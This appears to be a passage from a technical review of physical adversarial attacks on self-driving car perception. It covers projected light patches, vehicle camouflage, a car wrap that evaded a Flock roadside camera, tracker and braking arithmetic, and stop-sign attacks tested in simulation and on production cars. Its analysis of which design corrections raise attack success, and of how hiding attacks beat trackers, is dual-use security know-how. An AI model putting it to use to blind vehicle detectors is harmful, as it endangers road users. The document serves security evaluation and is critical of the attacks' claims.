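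Biton and colleagues tested the effect of surface colour by projecting NAP patches onto six otherwise identical ceramic cups. They used their strongest projector in dim light and averaged three runs for each cup.

| Cup | Fall in Faster R-CNN's score |
|---|---|
| White, light grey, yellow | 100% |
| Green | 78.44% |
| Orange | 46.22% |
| Blue | 44.76% |

This order is expected, since a projector can only add light. An attack on a parked car therefore depends on the car's color. A white van is a good target, and a black car would probably be a poor one, though the experiment included no black cup. Car paint is also glossier than most test surfaces, and windows let much of the light through.

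### A second lens and other detectors

Biton and colleagues don't describe any test with a separate victim camera or a moving camera. They measured the final score with the same camera they had used to learn the patch. The low scores show that the learning worked for that camera, but not that the patch would work against a car driving past.

The camera's two lenses, about 12 centimetres apart, provide the closest thing to a second viewpoint. The two-lens results use the higher of the two scores, so the patch had to hide the object from both lenses. The figures below are for DPatch against YOLOv3, with the car and the stop sign 1.5 metres away and the smaller objects closer.

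| Object | Printed patch, one lens | Projected patch, one lens | Projected patch, two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

Projection worked better than printing for every object. At a threshold of 0.25, it hid three of the four objects from one lens but only the stop sign from both. For the car, the distance between the lenses is equivalent to moving about 1.6 metres sideways at 20 metres from a real car, or less than five degrees. A car changing lanes moves further. The one-lens and two-lens scores may come from separate runs, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a patch learned from one position can be quite sensitive to a small change of view.

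In tests of NAP patches against Faster R-CNN, the car's score was 0 with either one or two lenses, but the cup's score rose from 0 with one lens to 0.64 with two.

The stop sign result is weaker than it looks because the sign was 30 centimetres across. A standard American sign is about 76 centimetres wide, so 1.5 metres from the test sign corresponds to less than 4 metres from a standard one, by which point a car has already reached the junction.

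#### Transfer

Biton and colleagues also tested their patches on detectors they had not used to design them, averaging ten runs for each object. The table shows how much the score fell for the two objects relevant to driving.

| Object and detector used for learning | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | SSD | RetinaNet | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Faster R-CNN | 100% | 47.1% | 100% | 23.9% | Missed without a patch |
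| Stop sign, Faster R-CNN | 14.9% | 32.7% | 100% | 0.1% | 33.3% |
| Car, YOLOv3 | 0.1% | 84.3% | 4.3% | 17.2% | Missed without a patch |
| Stop sign, YOLOv3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 31.4% |

Across all four objects, the published averages are 52.4% for patches learned on Faster R-CNN and 35.6% for those learned on YOLOv3. Both averages include the detector on which the patches were learned. Without it, they fall to 49% and 22%. For the car and the stop sign alone, patches learned on YOLOv3 lowered other detectors' scores by an average of 8%, a drop so small that the detectors would still find almost any object.

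In the row for the stop sign and Faster R-CNN, the patch cut the score by 14.9% on Faster R-CNN, the detector that guided it, and by 100% on SSD, a simpler detector. The larger drop does not necessarily show that the attack transferred, because SSD's score for the sign was probably lower to begin with. In a separate test with a potted plant, SSD scored 0.71 without a patch, compared with 0.96 for Faster R-CNN.

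That separate test also shows that lowering an object's score doesn't necessarily hide it. The researchers trained a new NAP patch on each of three detectors. The plant's score fell from 0.96 to 0.56 on Faster R-CNN, from 0.68 to 0.48 on RetinaNet and from 0.71 to 0.41 on SSD. Each detector would still report the plant at a threshold of 0.4, though Biton and colleagues count this as success against all three. The projected patches did better than printed ones.

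### The outdoor test

Biton and colleagues then took the projector, camera and computer outside and used NAP against YOLOv4 on a real parked car and a stop sign. They ran the test on university grounds, at times chosen to avoid pedestrians and traffic. Both targets scored 0.95 without a patch. By the last round, the car's score had fallen to 0 and the sign's to 0.39.

The detector's confidence threshold, a setting inside the victim vehicle, determines whether the sign counts as hidden. At the threshold of 0.4 that Lovisotto and colleagues used for YOLOv3, the detector would not report a sign that scored 0.39. It would report the same sign at a threshold of 0.3 or at Ultralytics' default of 0.25. An attacker outside the car cannot read or change the threshold.

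The car's score of 0 is below any threshold. This partly reduces the doubt about the laboratory work, because the target was a full-size vehicle that the detector had found with high confidence. The result is the study's best evidence that projected light can hide a parked car.

The result still comes from one car and one learning process. The scores fluctuated from round to round instead of declining steadily as they had indoors, which Biton and colleagues attribute to noise in the physical environment. The last round's score therefore describes only one moment. The share of later frames in which the car stayed hidden, once the patch had stopped changing, would be more useful. Their written account also gives no distance or light level, so it is hard to say how much of a vehicle's approach the result would cover or whether it would hold at midday.

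For road signs, SLAP remains the stronger evidence because Lovisotto and colleagues also tested it from a moving car. PAPLA adds a parked car as a target.

### A missed sign and a missed car

Missing a parked car is more likely to cause a collision than missing a stop sign. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign breaks a traffic rule, but it hits something only if another road user is crossing, and that person may see it coming and stop. A parked car blocking the lane will be there whenever the self-driving car arrives.

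Most parked cars are at the kerb, outside the path of traffic, so a self-driving car that fails to detect one may simply drive past it. The attack becomes dangerous when the parked car blocks the lane, for example because it has broken down or is double-parked, or when the self-driving car has to steer around something else. An attacker has to wait for such a situation or arrange one, whereas stop signs are already placed where failing to detect them is dangerous.

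The victim vehicle also has more ways to notice a parked car than a sign. The car is much larger, the vehicle should still avoid it if the detector labels it a "truck", and lidar can detect its shape without relying on how its surface looks. A stop sign conveys its instruction only through its appearance, so hiding it from the camera removes more of the available information.

A sign's position also makes it easier to project onto than a parked car. The pattern has to be on the side that faces approaching traffic. For a car in the lane, the attacker has to shine the projector onto its rear from behind or from the roadside, and the victim vehicle may block the beam as it gets close. A sign stands above the traffic and to one side, which leaves more room for a beam to pass.

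### When the owner alters the car

An attacker who doesn't own a parked car has to hide it from a distance, but the owner can paint or wrap the whole body. The pattern covers every side, needs no projector and travels with the car, so it could also work on a moving vehicle. Researchers call this vehicle camouflage, and most of them design it in a driving simulator, where they can render the same car from thousands of positions.

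*R-PGA* (2026) is a recent example. It builds a three-dimensional model of the car from photographs and separates the colour of the surface from the light falling on it, so that the computer can show the camouflage under different lighting. It also changes how the training conditions are chosen. Instead of treating all views alike, as expectation over transformation does, it keeps a running record of how hard each view is and draws view i with probability

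P(i) = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ),

where wᵢ is the recorded difficulty. A view whose difficulty is higher by 1 comes up about 2.7 times as often. In simulation, this change reduced average precision across six detectors from 0.097 to 0.068.

The physical test used printed stickers on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. Over about 1,200 photographs, the camouflage cut YOLOv3's average precision from 0.91 to 0.28. It worked best in normal light, where average precision fell to 0.18, and less well in strong light (0.30) and low light (0.36). The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car, and looked down at angles of 30 and 60 degrees. A drone or a camera on a pole might have that view, but a camera behind a windscreen looks at the car ahead almost horizontally.

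The same experiment shows that camouflage can lose much of its effect outside simulation. One pattern tested for comparison came from *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), which assumes full knowledge of YOLOv3 and treats other detectors as black boxes. The pattern lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 0.53 to 0.12 in simulation and from 0.91 to 0.56 on the model car.

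Newer detectors resist the camouflage better. *R-PGA* computed its camouflage on YOLOv3, which dates from 2018, and also tested it in simulation on DINO and GLIP, two larger and more recent models. Average precision fell from 0.90 to 0.74 on DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 on GLIP. Both models still found the car most of the time, although the paper describes the result as compromising even the most advanced vision systems.

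#### Moving cameras and random patterns

*ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) retested three published camouflages in a newer simulator, alongside its own camouflage and a random pattern, all on the same Audi. The detector was DETR, which was not used to design any of the published camouflages. The table gives DETR's average precision, where 1 means it found the car reliably.

| Covering | Fixed camera, clear noon | Fixed camera, night | Camera flying over | Camera circling far out |
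|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Random pattern | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| CAMOU (2019) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| FCA (2022) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| RAUCA (2024) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Phute and colleagues' own | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

From a fixed, raised camera, the two best camouflages hid the car completely in all nine kinds of weather and light. None of the camouflages hid it from a moving camera. A pattern can therefore work perfectly in a test with a still camera and fail once the view changes. PAPLA has not yet been tested with a changing view.

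At night and in heavy fog, the random pattern hid the car as completely as the best camouflage did, although the detector found the ordinary car every time. Without this comparison, readers would credit CAMOU and FCA with night results that any busy pattern could have achieved. Phute and colleagues also tested a wider set of 100 simulated set-ups with various objects, and in 14 of them the detector missed the object without any attack. They argue that the usual success rate, the share of frames in which the detector misses the target, wrongly assumes that the detector would find the target in every frame without an attack.

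Each of the remaining 86 set-ups had its own newly optimised texture. These textures succeeded against cars in 4 of 8 set-ups, stop signs in 3 of 10, pedestrians in 1 of 10 and bicycles in 5 of 8. PAPLA's difficulty with bicycles therefore comes from the projector, not from detectors being especially good at recognising them. With so few set-ups for each object, the ranking is only a rough guide.

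#### Camouflage that blends in

In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to repaint a vehicle in the style of its surroundings, or of something common in that kind of scene, such as grass or buildings, while lowering the detector's score. On photographs of everyday scenes, the edits cut Faster R-CNN's average precision from 85.6% to about 16%.

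For the physical test, they projected the edited pictures onto 3D-printed models 18 centimetres long, in near darkness, with a phone camera right beside the projector. They report success in all 15 cases. A detection counted only if its score exceeded 0.806 for everyday scenes or 0.948 for aerial ones. Those thresholds gave the best balance of missed and false detections on other images, but they are very high for a self-driving car. Some of the vehicles counted as hidden scored as high as 0.71. A detector with a threshold of 0.25, or even 0.5, would have reported them.

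Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method edits single images and does not model the vehicle's shape or changes in viewpoint. Like the PAPLA tests, their physical experiment shows that a pattern works from the position of the attacker's own camera.

#### A wrapped car and a roadside camera

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the motoring channel Donut Media covered their own 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated camouflage pattern and drove it past a roadside camera made by Flock, whose cameras read number plates and identify vehicles. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, Swearingen had run about 31 million tests beforehand. The camera recorded the Yaris, but its software did not classify it as a car.

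This threat model is almost the reverse of PAPLA's. The person altering the car owns it and wants privacy from a fixed camera while driving past. They do not want other vehicles to drive into the car. They can spend months on the pattern, cover the entire body and choose when to pass the camera.

Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), a fuller account published in September, reports that the system detected the unwrapped Yaris with more than 90% confidence and still detected it with the body wrapped. At some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows too. Even with full access, many computer tests and a stationary camera to fool, the owner still needed to cover almost the whole car.

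Swearingen says that the camera saves a picture only if its confidence score for a car is at least 0.75. If that is right, lowering the score from 0.90 to 0.74 is enough to stop the camera from saving a picture. A driving system with a threshold of 0.25 would still detect the car at 0.74. The public demonstration did not include a driving system.

Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech report on the project, notes that Swearingen tested against eleven vision models and that, by the project's own account, no single pattern reliably fools them all. Nobody had published an independent audit or the raw logs of the Flock test. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns secret so that camera operators cannot retrain their models on them.

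Owners can lawfully wrap their own cars in many circumstances, which is another difference between them and strangers who interfere with other people's cars. According to Centrum.cz, Czech law does not directly forbid such a pattern on the bodywork, but the owner must register a change of colour within ten days and keep the number plate legible. The front side windows must let through at least 70% of the light, so an opaque wrap over them would be illegal.

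## When a missed detection changes what the car does

An attack can hide a stop sign from the detector in most frames without changing how the car drives. The outcome depends on whether the tracker has a record of the sign when the car reaches the last point where it can brake safely.

### The last safe braking point

A car that travels at speed v and slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

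d = v² / (2a)

to stop. Wang and colleagues, in their 2023 study of stop sign attacks, tested braking at 6 metres per second squared, about as hard as a car can brake, and at a gentler 3.4. The last column below gives the distance a car covers in two seconds, the time after which the tracker in Jia and colleagues' tracking study drops an undetected object.

| Speed | Stopping distance, hard braking | Stopping distance, gentler braking | Distance covered in 2 seconds |
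|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 10 m | 18 m | 22 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 15 m | 26 m | 27 m |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 20 m | 36 m | 31 m |

To stop in time from 30 mph with hard braking, the car must be tracking the sign when it is 15 metres away. To erase a sign that the car is already tracking, the attacker must make the detector miss it in every frame from about 42 metres to 15, because a single detection resets the tracker's count of missed frames. Jia and colleagues estimate that this requires a success rate of over 98%. Even 59 misses in 60 frames, or 98.3%, would leave the track in place. If frames were independent, a detector that missed the sign 98% of the time would miss it 60 times in a row in only about 30% of attempts.

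The 98% figure depends on the tracker's settings, though. Wang and colleagues list much shorter limits for two public driving systems: Apollo drops a track after 6 missed frames, and Autoware.AI, an earlier version of Autoware, after 5. At 20 frames a second, 6 frames last 0.3 seconds, and a car at 30 mph covers 4 metres in that time. For any given 6 frames, a detector that missed the sign 90% of the time would have a 53% chance of missing it in all of them.

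A tracker can also help the attacker. Jia and colleagues designed a patch that makes the detector report an object's box slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker calculates a false sideways speed from the displaced box and predicts the object's next position in the wrong place, so it may fail to match the true box when the detector reports it again. On 20 clips of recorded driving, fooling the detector for three frames in a row nearly always caused this failure. Attacks that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time.

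This was a digital test, and the attack is less useful for hiding an object than its success rate suggests. The real object gets a new track after 6 detections, which take a fifth of a second. A car at 30 mph covers less than 3 metres in that time. The false track can last two seconds, so the method is better suited to making a parked car seem to pull out. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out rules for tracing errors through a driving system. They rate any attack that succeeds in under 90% of frames as inconsistent, but accept that tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one.

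### Published attacks in a simulated car

For several years, hardly anyone checked whether stop sign attacks changed how a car drives. In their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues found that only 7.4% of the work on camera object detection included a test of the whole driving system. A comparable survey of drone security had found whole-system tests in every attack paper.

Shen and colleagues then ran three attacks in a driving simulator: *ShapeShifter*, the 2018 stickers from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, and the pattern from Zhao and colleagues' *Seeing isn't Believing*. They used 45 combinations of speed (10 to 30 mph), lighting and weather. *ShapeShifter* hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but it made the car cross the stop line only at 10 mph, and the other two attacks never made it cross.

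*ShapeShifter* succeeds only below a certain speed because of the tracker. A car takes 2.2 seconds to cover 10 metres at 10 mph, which is long enough for a two-second track to expire, but only 0.75 seconds at 30 mph. To check the simulator, Shen and colleagues compared its detection results with those from 20 real drives past an altered sign and found an average correlation of 0.75. That is fairly good agreement about when the detector fails, but it provides little evidence about how a real car would brake.

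#### Ten runs at each speed

Wang and colleagues covered faster roads and based their simulation on footage of real signs. They chose the most effective published attack on each of four detectors, printed the altered signs at full size and put them at the roadside. They filmed along the lane from 45 metres away to 4 metres away, in nine stretches, and measured how often the detector found the sign in each. Earlier researchers had often filmed while moving straight towards the sign, which no car in its lane would do.

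They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign on a sunny day. In each frame, the simulator supplied a correct detection, and the software randomly kept or deleted it according to the rate measured at that distance. The remaining detections went to a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and the speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They ran each attack ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph from varying starting positions.

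| Attack | Detector | Frames in which the detector missed the sign | Runs in which the car crossed the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

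Zhao and colleagues' attack on YOLO v3 shows why the misses had no effect. At 30 mph, the car has to start braking about 15 metres from the sign. Between 20 and 15 metres, YOLO v3 found an ordinary sign in every frame and the altered one in 90.4% of frames. The car crosses those 5 metres in 0.37 seconds, or about seven frames at 20 frames a second, and the detector would typically find the altered sign in six or seven of them. Most of the attack's successes came further away, where they could not prevent the car from having a record of the sign when it had to brake.

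The 71.2% figure is also much less impressive than it looks, because YOLO v2 is poor at finding any distant stop sign.

| Distance | Ordinary sign missed | Sign with stickers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m (four stretches) | 100% | 100% |

The detector's average miss rate over the nine stretches is 71.2% with the stickers and 66.4% without them. Almost all of the attack's apparent success came from distances at which the detector would have missed the sign anyway. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. Phute and colleagues object to success rates that ignore what a detector misses without an attack, and their objection applies here.

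The finding of zero violations in every row is less general than it might seem, because Wang and colleagues treated each frame in the simulation as a separate random draw. A real detector's misses tend to come in runs, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A long run of misses can end a track when the same number of scattered misses would not, so the simulation may have underestimated the attacks' effect.

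Gentler braking, which makes the ride more comfortable, also helped the attacker. In a later test at 35 mph, the unimproved YOLO v5 attack never succeeded if the car could brake hard. With gentler braking, the car has to decide to stop 36 metres away instead of 20, and the same attack made it cross the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's.

### Two faults in the attacks

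Wang and colleagues traced the failures to the way researchers had computed the patterns. Earlier work that used expectation over transformation had chosen the size of the sign in the simulated views uniformly within some range. A car approaching at a steady speed does not record all sizes equally often. If L is the sign's real width, f the camera's focal length and D the distance, the sign's width in the image is

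s = fL / D.

The sign grows slowly while it is far away and quickly at the end. For a camera that takes η frames a second in a car at speed v, the number of frames recorded per unit of size is

dF/ds = ηfL / (vs²).

The sign appears at twice the image size only a quarter as often, so uniform sampling devotes too much of the calculation to the few frames in which the sign is large.

Researchers had also erred by picking the range of sizes without considering the car. Frames inside the braking distance cannot change whether it stops in time, and an attack is unnecessary in frames where the detector would miss an ordinary sign. The useful range lies between those limits. Designing a pattern to work outside that range as well can make it less effective inside it, as Wang and colleagues showed with the stickers in a separate simulation. A pattern computed for a wide range of sizes hid the sign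 in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 metres but in at most 6.1% between 5 and 20 metres. A pattern computed only for smaller sizes hid it in 37% to 81% of frames between 5 and 20 metres.

Correcting both faults made a large difference. The table shows the share of runs in which the simulated car crossed the stop line.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Realistic sizes | Useful range | Both corrections |
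|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

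The average rose from zero to around 70%. The 10% result also required an extra adjustment to smooth the pattern. Over all distances, the share of missed frames rose by only about a third, but within the useful range it more than doubled, from 31% to 69%.

Higher speeds helped the attacker because a faster car has to start braking further from the sign, where the sign is smaller in the image and the patterns work better. Against YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the corrected pattern hid the sign in about 98% of frames between 35 and 20 metres. At 25 mph, the car could still stop if it detected the sign 10 metres away. Without the smoothing, the pattern worked in only 4.3% of frames between 15 and 10 metres.

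The table leaves out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. Wang and colleagues compared only cases in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign, so with these older detectors it presumably did not always stop at those speeds. That is hard to reconcile with their first set of results, which lists no violations for ordinary signs at any speed.

The original finding does not hold for every object. Wang and colleagues also tested an earlier attack that uses a patterned T-shirt to hide a pedestrian. Even without their corrections, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and with them it did so in 82%. The published stop sign attacks failed because of where they worked along the car's approach, and an attack on another object may work in a more dangerous place. But these tests used digitally altered footage, and all the attacks in the study assumed full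 knowledge of the detector.

### Four production cars

Most of the same group then tested the published attacks on commercially available cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent models from major brands. They don't disclose which four, but all are from this list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

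They tested three attacks: the 2018 stickers, Zhao and colleagues' attack and the one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each kind of sign. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limit signs and one recognises both, so there were five functions to attack and 30 combinations of pattern and function.

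The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph, the site's speed limit, three times for each pattern. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign.

Two of the 30 combinations worked, each in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the car that recognises both kinds of sign. One used the stickers computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other used Zhao and colleagues' attack computed on YOLO v5. The remaining 28 never worked, and all the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

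The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests between research models. Those earlier rates also poorly predicted which attack would work on the cars. The stickers had transferred only 18.9% of the time but fooled one of the cars. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* had reported a transfer rate of 89.8% and success on an unnamed production car, but its attack fooled none of these four.

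Three runs are enough to show that the two successful attacks were not flukes, but they are much weaker evidence that the other attacks don't work. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three runs in 34% of tests. Wang, Xie and colleagues explain that more runs would have taken long enough for the daylight to change between them.

The low speed also limits what the test shows. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the camera had about six times as many chances to detect the sign as it would on an ordinary road. In addition, the test measured the dashboard display, not braking. If the symbol is missing, the driver loses a reminder but can still see the sign.

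The paper estimates that the results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That calculation counts all sales by the five possible brands, including the one the team did not test, and assumes that one model represents its whole brand. Four cars are a much broader sample than the single car in earlier work, but they do not support such a precise figure.

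### Signs kept until the car passes them

While trying to explain the low success rate, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory far longer than a tracker does. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, and removed the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had stood.

Three of the four cars behaved every time as if the sign were still there. A speed limit symbol appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the empty spot, while a stop sign symbol stayed on until the car had passed it. Wang, Xie and colleagues call this design spatial memorization because the car discards a detected sign after reaching a certain place, not after a certain time. The design suits road signs, which don't move and apply from a fixed point.

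Spatial memorization also makes it harder to hide a sign. A car that has recorded the sign at any point in the approach will display it, even if the detector misses it in every later frame, so the attack has to work from the moment the sign comes into range.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that this may be a major reason for the low success rate, but their results for each car show that it can't be the only one.

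| Car | Keeps a sign until it passes? | Patterns that hid the stop sign | Patterns that hid the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0 of 6 | Not recognised by this car |
| 2 | Yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | Yes | Not recognised by this car | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | Yes | Not recognised by this car | 0 of 6 |

Differences between the cars' detectors and the surrogates are at least as plausible an explanation for the cars' resistance as the memory is, and for car 1 they are the more likely one. If the memory were the main obstacle, car 1 should have been the easiest to fool, but it resisted all six patterns, and the only car that failed has the memory.

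### Success at every moment or at any moment

Suppose that a car has n separate chances to record a sign on its approach, and that an attack succeeds with probability p at each. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, whereas an appearing attack has to succeed only once. If the chances are independent, the probabilities of overall success are

hiding: pⁿ

appearing: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success at each moment | Hiding attack over nine moments | Appearing attack over nine moments |
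|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0% | 61% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 91% | Almost 100% |

A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment still fails in most approaches. To hide a sign in 90% of approaches, it would have to work 98.8% of the time at each moment. An appearing attack succeeds in most approaches even if it works only 10% of the time at each moment.

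Independence is a strong assumption because the light, the print and the detector stay the same throughout an approach, so an attack that has just worked will probably work again a moment later. If all nine moments succeeded or failed together, a hiding attack with a 90% chance at each would succeed 90% of the time. The true rate probably lies between 39%, the rate under independence, and 90%. Correlation lowers the success rate of an appearing attack, because repeated tries help it less.

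Wang, Xie and colleagues use the same reasoning in their own measures, but they let the success rate vary with distance. They divide the detection distance d into n equal stretches and take fᵢ, the share of frames in which the attack works in stretch i, as its chance at each moment there. If the car needs t seconds to record a sign, it has d/(vt) chances at speed v. The estimated success of a hiding attack is then

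SysHA = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ, where k = d / (nvt).

For an appearing attack, the measure is one minus the same product with each fᵢ replaced by 1 − fᵢ. The formula reduces to pⁿ when the success rate is constant and each stretch contains one moment.

The result depends heavily on the recording time t, which outsiders do not know. The parked-car test shows only that one second is enough. Over 30 metres at 30 mph, a recording time of a quarter of a second gives nine moments, and an attack with a 90% success rate at each moment hides the sign at all nine 39% of the time. The figure rises to 79% with a recording time of one second and falls below 1% with a twentieth of a second. Wang, Xie and colleagues average their results over 20 recording times in this range and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

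The same arithmetic shows how much the 5 mph limit may have affected the tests on real cars. At that speed, a car with a quarter-second recording time has about 54 chances to record the sign over 30 metres, so the same attack would hide it in fewer than 1% of approaches.

The measure gives much lower attack success rates than a simple average over frames when it is applied to printed stop signs filmed outdoors and the attacker has full knowledge of the detector.

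| Attack | Average share of frames missed | Estimated overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 47.5% | 5.2% |

On six detectors that the attacks had not been computed for, the average success rate fell from 39.1% of frames to 12.6% overall. Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack had a higher success rate overall than per frame. When the attacker had full knowledge, it worked in only about a third as many frames as their hiding attack, yet its estimated overall success rate was 87.6%. On unfamiliar detectors, the estimated overall rate was 64.2%, compared with 12.4% for hiding.

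#### The dashboard and the brakes

This measure describes whether the dashboard ever shows the sign, not whether the car can stop in time. If the detector first finds a stop sign when the car is 5 metres away, the hiding attack counts as a failure, even though a car at 30 mph would have needed to start braking at least 10 metres earlier.

This difference changes how we should judge Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack. Its estimated success rate is only 45.1% because YOLO v3 often detected the sign in the last 15 metres. Between 30 and 15 metres, the detector missed the sign in at least 99% of frames. By the 2023 study's reasoning, a car at 30 mph could easily have reached its braking point with no record of the sign.

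Yet that study used the same published method against the same detector, and there YOLO v3 found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 20 and 15 metres. In 2023, the team printed images supplied by Zhao and colleagues, but for the later paper they reproduced the attack themselves. The two prints lead to nearly opposite conclusions, so the absence of violations in 2023 may reflect that particular print more than the method. Neither paper reports a simulated drive with the newer print.

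### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work supports the idea that false signs are easier to produce than missing ones, but a car will brake for a false sign only if it detects the sign early enough. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack* (2025) reports tests of fake signs on two production cars, with ten drives for each arrangement. In 97% of the drives, the cars displayed a speed limit or a children-crossing warning that did not exist. One brief detection may be enough to produce such a display. In a separate simulation of a complete driving system, the new fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three older designs never did. The detector recognised one of the older designs only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the drive.

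*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) shows a similar imbalance with a very different attacker, a cooperating car that sends the victim slightly false position data. The false data shifts where other vehicles appear to be by up to half a metre. In simulation, this caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads. When the attack aimed to make a stopped vehicle appear outside the victim's lane, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 cases. These are few cases, but the simulation covered the full chain of tracking, prediction and speed control.

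The effect of a successful attack also depends on the car's other safeguards. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated OpenPilot approaching slower traffic at 50 mph. They fed it a wrong distance to the car in front, the kind of error that patches had caused in earlier work, instead of showing it a patch. This assumes that the attack works consistently, which the stop sign studies put in doubt.

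Every attacked run without safeguards ended in an accident, compared with about one in ten runs without an attack. The table shows how many of those accidents each safeguard prevented on its own.

| Safeguard | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses separate, correct data | 100% |
| Emergency braking that uses the same false data | 19% |
| Driver who reacts in 2 seconds | 55% |
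| Driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds | 40% |

Emergency braking was reliable only if the attack did not affect its data. A supervising driver helped, but even one who reacted within a second prevented only 53% of the accidents. These figures are rough because Chen and colleagues modelled the driver with fixed rules. They still show that a supervising driver is weaker protection against a missed or misplaced car than against a missed stop sign, because the driver may have very little time to notice that the system is not slowing down.

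Few tests so far measure how an attack changes the car's movements. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites the 2023 stop sign results as a reason to test on hardware, but its vehicles are small robots travelling at 1 to 2 metres per second, and it measures steering errors rather than missed detections. *AD²* (2026) describes research of this kind as very limited for cars that use one end-to-end network instead of separate stages.

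## Vehicles with lidar, several cameras or language models

The threat models for most of the hiding attacks described so far assume a car that relies on one camera and one detector. These attacks may have little effect on a car with lidar or a second camera. A car whose driving model can read text is open to a different kind of attack.

Researchers rarely attack combinations of sensors. Of the 48 papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 17 target cameras, 17 target lidar, 7 target radar and only 7 target systems that combine sensors. Sixteen of the 48 propose combining sensors as a defence, but Khan and colleagues found no evidence in those papers that this would withstand the attack in question.

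Many driverless cars combine sensors. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) names Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu's Apollo as systems that typically merge camera and lidar results, and Khan and colleagues describe a continuing shift towards this approach. Cameras are cheaper and support most driver-assistance features, such as reading signs and following lanes. An attack that works only on cameras is therefore a more direct threat to an ordinary car with driver assistance than to a driverless taxi with lidar.

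### What lidar measures

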